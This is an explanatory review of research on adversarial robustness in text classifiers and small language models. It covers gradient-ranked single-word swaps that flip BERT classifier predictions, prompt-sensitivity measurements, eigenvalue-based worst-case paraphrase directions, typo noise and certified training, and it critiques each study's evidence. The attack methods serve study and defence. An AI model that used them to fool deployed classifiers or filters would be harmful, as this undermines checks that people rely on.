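Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, use the estimate to choose which word swaps to test. For each word in a classifier's vocabulary, they wanted to count the correctly classified sentences that the classifier would get wrong if that word replaced one word in the sentence. Running the classifier on every swap gives the exact count, but with a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, this took 720 seconds per sentence on news articles and 415 on film reviews.

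Their shortcut works as follows:

1. Replace one word with the mask token, a placeholder that BERT learns to fill in during training.
2. Compute the log-probability of the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the placeholder's embedding.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, estimate the log-probability after putting that word in the gap.
4. Do this at every position, then run the classifier on the swaps with the lowest estimates first, stopping after a fixed number of failures in a row.

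A further pass tries words that have already flipped many other sentences of the same class.

The exact search found no flip at any position for 90.9% of sentence–word pairs in the news data and 83.8% in the film reviews. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues report higher figures for the same kind of classifier, 91.5% and 86.4%, as expected from a search that can miss flips but never reports false ones. These results support using the estimate to rank swaps, but they don't show how close the estimated log-probabilities were to the true ones.

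The starting point of the expansion also mattered. Starting from the original word instead of the placeholder takes only one backward pass per sentence, rather than one per position, but it found fewer flips in the same running time. This may be because the placeholder is more neutral than a word that already favours some class, although the experiments don't test this.

These counts include swaps that change the meaning, such as replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in a review, which should change its class. When Xu and colleagues also required the new sentence to be similar to the old one, a single swap could still change the predicted class of at least 73% of correctly classified test sentences in each of eight classifier-dataset combinations. Human raters judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news articles and 93% of the altered film reviews. In the remaining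 cases, the classifier may have been right to change its prediction.

They also trained classifiers to resist such swaps, applying the swap with the lowest estimated log-probability to half of each training batch. On film reviews, the share of pairs with no flip rose from 86.4% to 99.8% for training sentences. The improvement carried over poorly to new sentences, where the share was only 83.1%. A single swap could still flip 61.8% of test sentences, down from 93.5%, partly because an attacker has 30,000 words to choose from and needs only one that works.

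### Prompts with the same meaning

A word swap changes one embedding, whereas rewording a whole prompt changes many. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (April 2026), Liu and Chu use the first-order expansion to explain why language models give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing.

The experiments used 11 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than 4 billion parameters. They combined 500 examples from each of five datasets, four of multiple-choice questions and one of open-ended instructions, with 12 prompt templates, which are different wordings placed around the same question. The output studied was the log-probability of one token, either the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question or the last token of a reference response to an instruction.

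At each layer, Liu and Chu multiplied the length of the log-probability's gradient by the distance between two prompts' hidden states. Gradients were largest in the early layers. Distances grew with depth, from almost zero to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B, and the product tended to rise with depth in every model. Liu and Chu treat the product as an upper bound on the change in log-probability. They conclude that models spread out the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning, which keeps the bound too high to guarantee that the change is close to zero.

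They contrast this with a ResNet image classifier, whose middle layers bring images of the same class closer together. But for the image classifier, they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Hidden states often get longer with depth, and two vectors at a fixed angle move apart as they lengthen, so the growth in distance is weak evidence of dispersal.

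Liu and Chu also compared the product, averaged over layers, with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity. For each question, the score is the share of template pairs where the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. A model that answers correctly with 9 of the 12 templates scores 27/66, or 0.41, on that question. The highest possible score with 12 templates is 0.55, reached when half the answers are correct.

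Within each model family, models with a higher average product also had higher scores. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives only a plot with fitted lines, without coefficients. Each family has just two or three models, and these also differ in size and accuracy, so the product may not drive the score.

### Problems with the argument

The product isn't a true upper bound, because Liu and Chu drop the remainder on the assumption that the prompts lie close together. Yet their main finding is that the hidden states end up far apart. A distance of 70 may be too far for the linear estimate, depending on how quickly the gradient changes between the two states, which they did not measure.

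Even a valid upper bound would not explain large changes, because the bound can be large when the actual change is zero. The product of the gradient's norm and the norm of the hidden-state difference equals the size of the linear estimate only if the difference points exactly along the gradient or against it. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.018 with the gradient, so the linear estimate would be around 2% of the product. Many language models also rescale the final hidden state to a standard length before the output layer. Doubling that state then has almost no effect on the logits, although the product can be large.

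Liu and Chu also repeated the measurements using a digit from 0 to 9 instead of an answer letter as the output token. The product used as the bound was higher for digits, but the measured change in log-probability was much lower. The higher product makes sense if the model gives digits little probability, because softmax barely shrinks the gradient of an unlikely token's log-probability.

The dot product of the gradient and the hidden-state difference would have been more informative than the product of their lengths, because it can be compared directly with the measured change in both sign and size. Computing it requires no extra backward pass.

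A change in one answer's log-probability isn't enough to tell whether the model's choice flips. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. After the second kind, a model may start its reply with a new line or a phrase such as "The answer is". The log-probabilities of all the answer letters then fall, perhaps by a lot, but their order stays the same. The log-ratio of two answer letters' probabilities would cancel this shared fall.

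The same problem affects another of their results. In all but two of the models, the templates explained much more of the variation in the answer token's logit than the questions did. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so some of that variation may have no effect on the output.

### Overwriting hidden states

Liu and Chu also ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of a second prompt with the same meaning, and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the answer's log-probability with the one the second prompt normally produces. The table gives the mean absolute difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.

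| Layer overwritten | Mean difference in log-probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | – |
| One quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 71% |

Overwriting reduced the difference in all 11 models on the four multiple-choice datasets, and reduced it more at later layers. Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that hidden-state distance causes prompt sensitivity.

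After overwriting, the distance at that layer is zero, so the inequality predicts a difference of zero, but the measured differences were 0.73 or more. Some information from the first prompt must have survived, because replacing the hidden states at every token position would have given the remaining layers identical inputs and made the difference zero.

The likely explanation is that they overwrote only one position, perhaps the last. Later layers could still get information from the first prompt's other tokens through attention, which lets each position draw on earlier ones. The paper does not state which positions the hidden state covers, but the gradient and the difference in the paper have the dimensions of a single token's vector.

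If so, even the linear estimate is incomplete. At any layer before the last, the output depends on the hidden states at many positions, and the full first-order estimate is

$$\Delta\log p \approx \sum_i \nabla_{h_i}\log p\cdot\Delta h_i$$

where $i$ runs over the token positions. This sum requires a way of matching positions, and prompts of different lengths don't provide an obvious one.

Attention also offers a simpler explanation for the effect of depth, since a later overwrite leaves fewer layers that can use information from the first prompt. The experiment shows that the overwritten states carry much of the difference between prompts, but we would expect this result even if gradient length times distance had no predictive value.

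### Which rewordings move hidden states most

Liu and Chu made seven kinds of change to a prompt and measured how far each moved the hidden states. Typing errors usually moved them farthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases that replaced one to three words. They suggest that typing errors most disrupt how a model splits words into tokens.

In Qwen1.5, replacing a word in the second half of the template moved the hidden states more in the smaller models, while replacing one in the first half moved them more in the largest. GPT-2 and Pythia did not show this pattern.

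The paper also contradicts itself on whether hidden states move more when a word is replaced or when tokens are misaligned, meaning that an added word or a moved instruction changes their positions. The main text, based on Qwen1.5-4B, says misalignment moves the hidden states more. The appendix says replacing a word moves them more "in all cases", but still describes its results as agreeing with the main text. All these comparisons measure only how far the hidden states move, so a rewording that ranks high may still have little effect on the answer.

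### A budget set by a second model

Distance in a classifier's own hidden space is a poor measure of how much a paraphrase changes a text's meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, June 2026) proposes a model of paraphrasing that uses a second network to set the limit on this change. This reference network turns each text into a vector, and a paraphrase is allowed if its vector lies within a distance $\eta$ of the original's.

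Since paraphrases are discrete, they approximate them near a given text with a continuous vector $u$. To first order, $u$ moves the classifier's representation by $J_M u$ and the reference network's vector by $J_P u$, where $J_M$ and $J_P$ are matrices of first derivatives. The squared lengths of these movements are $u^\top A u$ and $u^\top B u$, with $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. Finding the allowed change that moves the classifier's representation farthest is a generalised eigenvalue problem:

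$$Au = \lambda Bu$$

The representation can move by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest solution for $\lambda$, and the matching eigenvector gives the direction. Because the two networks respond differently to the same change, the best direction moves the classifier's representation a long way while the reference network barely responds.

That eigenvector usually isn't the best direction for a flip, which depends only on movement towards a boundary. With $g_j$ as the gradient difference with respect to $u$, the linearised flip condition is

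$$m_j \le \eta\sqrt{g_j^\top B^{-1} g_j}$$

The square root is the dual norm for this budget, and the best direction is $B^{-1}g_j$.

In the running example, suppose the reference network is four times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first, so that $B$ has 1 and 16 on its diagonal. The dual norm of $g_C = (-3,-4)$ is then $\sqrt{9+1} = 3.16$, and C reaches a tie at a budget of 0.63. The perturbation is (−0.6, −0.05), almost entirely in the first coordinate, to which the reference network is less sensitive.

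Suppose a change in the second coordinate moves the classifier's representation five times as far as the same change in the first, so $A$ has 1 and 25 on its diagonal. The largest eigenvalue is 25/16, and its eigenvector points along the second coordinate. In that direction, it takes a budget of 2.0 to bring C level, about three times as much as in the best direction.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also account for the remainder. If $r$ is the largest remainder within the budget, a flip is certain in their continuous model when the estimated change exceeds the margin by more than $r$, and impossible when it falls short by more than $r$. The remainder can be large if the reference network barely responds to changes in some direction, because the budget then allows a long step in that direction.

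### Testing the paraphrase model

The linear estimate was tested on FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, using 190 sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly. One test replaced each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which makes small continuous changes possible. The estimate was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the true change was smaller than estimated.

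No real paraphrase in the experiments qualified at a budget below about 0.25, roughly eight times the largest budget at which the linear estimate was accurate. Even at the smaller budgets, the test isn't direct evidence about real text, because it started from a blurred version of each sentence in which the original token had only 42% of the weight.

Another test used generated paraphrases of 185 sentences, usually about 35 per sentence, and built the linear model from the movements they produced in the two networks. The model implied that about 97% of predictions could flip at the largest budgets, but the paraphrases flipped at most 39%. The gap arises partly because the linear model allows any weighted combination of paraphrases, including combinations that match no sentence. The generated paraphrases also did not cover most of the best direction.

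The model was better at ranking sentences. Its estimated flip distance for each sentence is the margin divided by the dual norm. When one sentence flipped within a typical budget and another did not, the estimate ordered them correctly 91% of the time. The rank correlation between estimated and actual flip distances was 0.58, and every actual distance was larger than its estimate.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the linear model used the classifier's responses to the same paraphrases whose flips it then predicted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also don't report how well the margin alone ranks the sentences, so it is unclear how much the geometry adds. They considered only the rival class with the smallest margin, which is not always the nearest one. The correlation covers 184 sentences that supposedly flipped, which is hard to reconcile with the 39% found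 by the search.

A simpler certificate replaces the dual norm with $\lambda^*$, which makes it valid for every boundary direction. On FinBERT, this typically shrank the certified budget by a factor of about 11 in the token-mixture test and 5 in the paraphrase test. Both certificates apply only to the linear model, so they don't prove anything about the sentences themselves.

### Small edits and small margins

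Most changes to a prompt come from users' ordinary mistakes, which are closer to random noise than to a worst-case attack. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (October 2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. Each question had a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one with errors in about 5% to 10% of its words.

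Heavier editing reduced overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Keyboard typos reduced it most, by up to 4 points. Correct answers flipped to wrong ones most often when the model had given the correct answer only slightly more probability than the next most likely one. Yu and colleagues sorted the correctly answered questions by this difference in probability, and the quarter with the smallest differences had the highest flip rate in all six models, at both levels of editing.

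The linear model for noise predicts this pattern. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the edits change the log-ratio between them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the margin is 0.2 and the flip probability is 42%. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the margin is 2.94 and the flip probability is about 0.2%. But Yu and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their results don't show whether some answers also flip because the model is unusually sensitive to the wording of the question.

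Probabilities were calculated over the available answers only, which removes any shift that affects all the answers equally. Even so, under heavier editing, the model with the larger average drop in the correct answer's log-probability lost less accuracy. The log-probability fell by 0.023 for Qwen3-32B and 0.018 for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy fell by 0.7 and 1.3 points respectively.

Shrinking the perturbation can also prevent flips. Running a spelling corrector on the heavily edited questions raised accuracy in all six models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

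### Certified training for text

If only one word can change, running the classifier on every allowed swap proves whether a flip is possible, since the list is finite. This becomes impractical when several words can change. At the speed of Xu and colleagues' exact search, testing every pair of swaps in a 43-word article would take about 14 years. Sampling paraphrases densely also requires too many tests, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the text can vary.

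Certified training bounds the effect of all allowed word swaps at once, without testing each combination. The developer lists the allowed replacements for each word and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate of their embeddings. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to give an upper limit on each rival class's gain over the correct class. If every limit is below the corresponding margin, no combination of listed words can flip the prediction. Training minimises the loss at these worst-case limits, so the network learns to keep them below its margins.

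The limits can be loose. Suppose only words 1 and 3 from the earlier table can replace the original word. Neither flips the prediction, because the larger of their gains for C is 1.9, just below the margin of 2. But the box around the embeddings runs from −0.5 to 0.3 in one coordinate and from −0.4 to 0 in the other. No allowed word has the embedding at the corner (−0.5, −0.4), but that point would give C a gain of 3.1, so the method can't certify the prediction.

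In deeper networks, the boxes usually get looser at each layer. Keeping them tight restricts what the network can learn, which tends to reduce its accuracy on unmodified text. The guarantee also covers only the listed replacements, not paraphrases that reorder the sentence or add a word.
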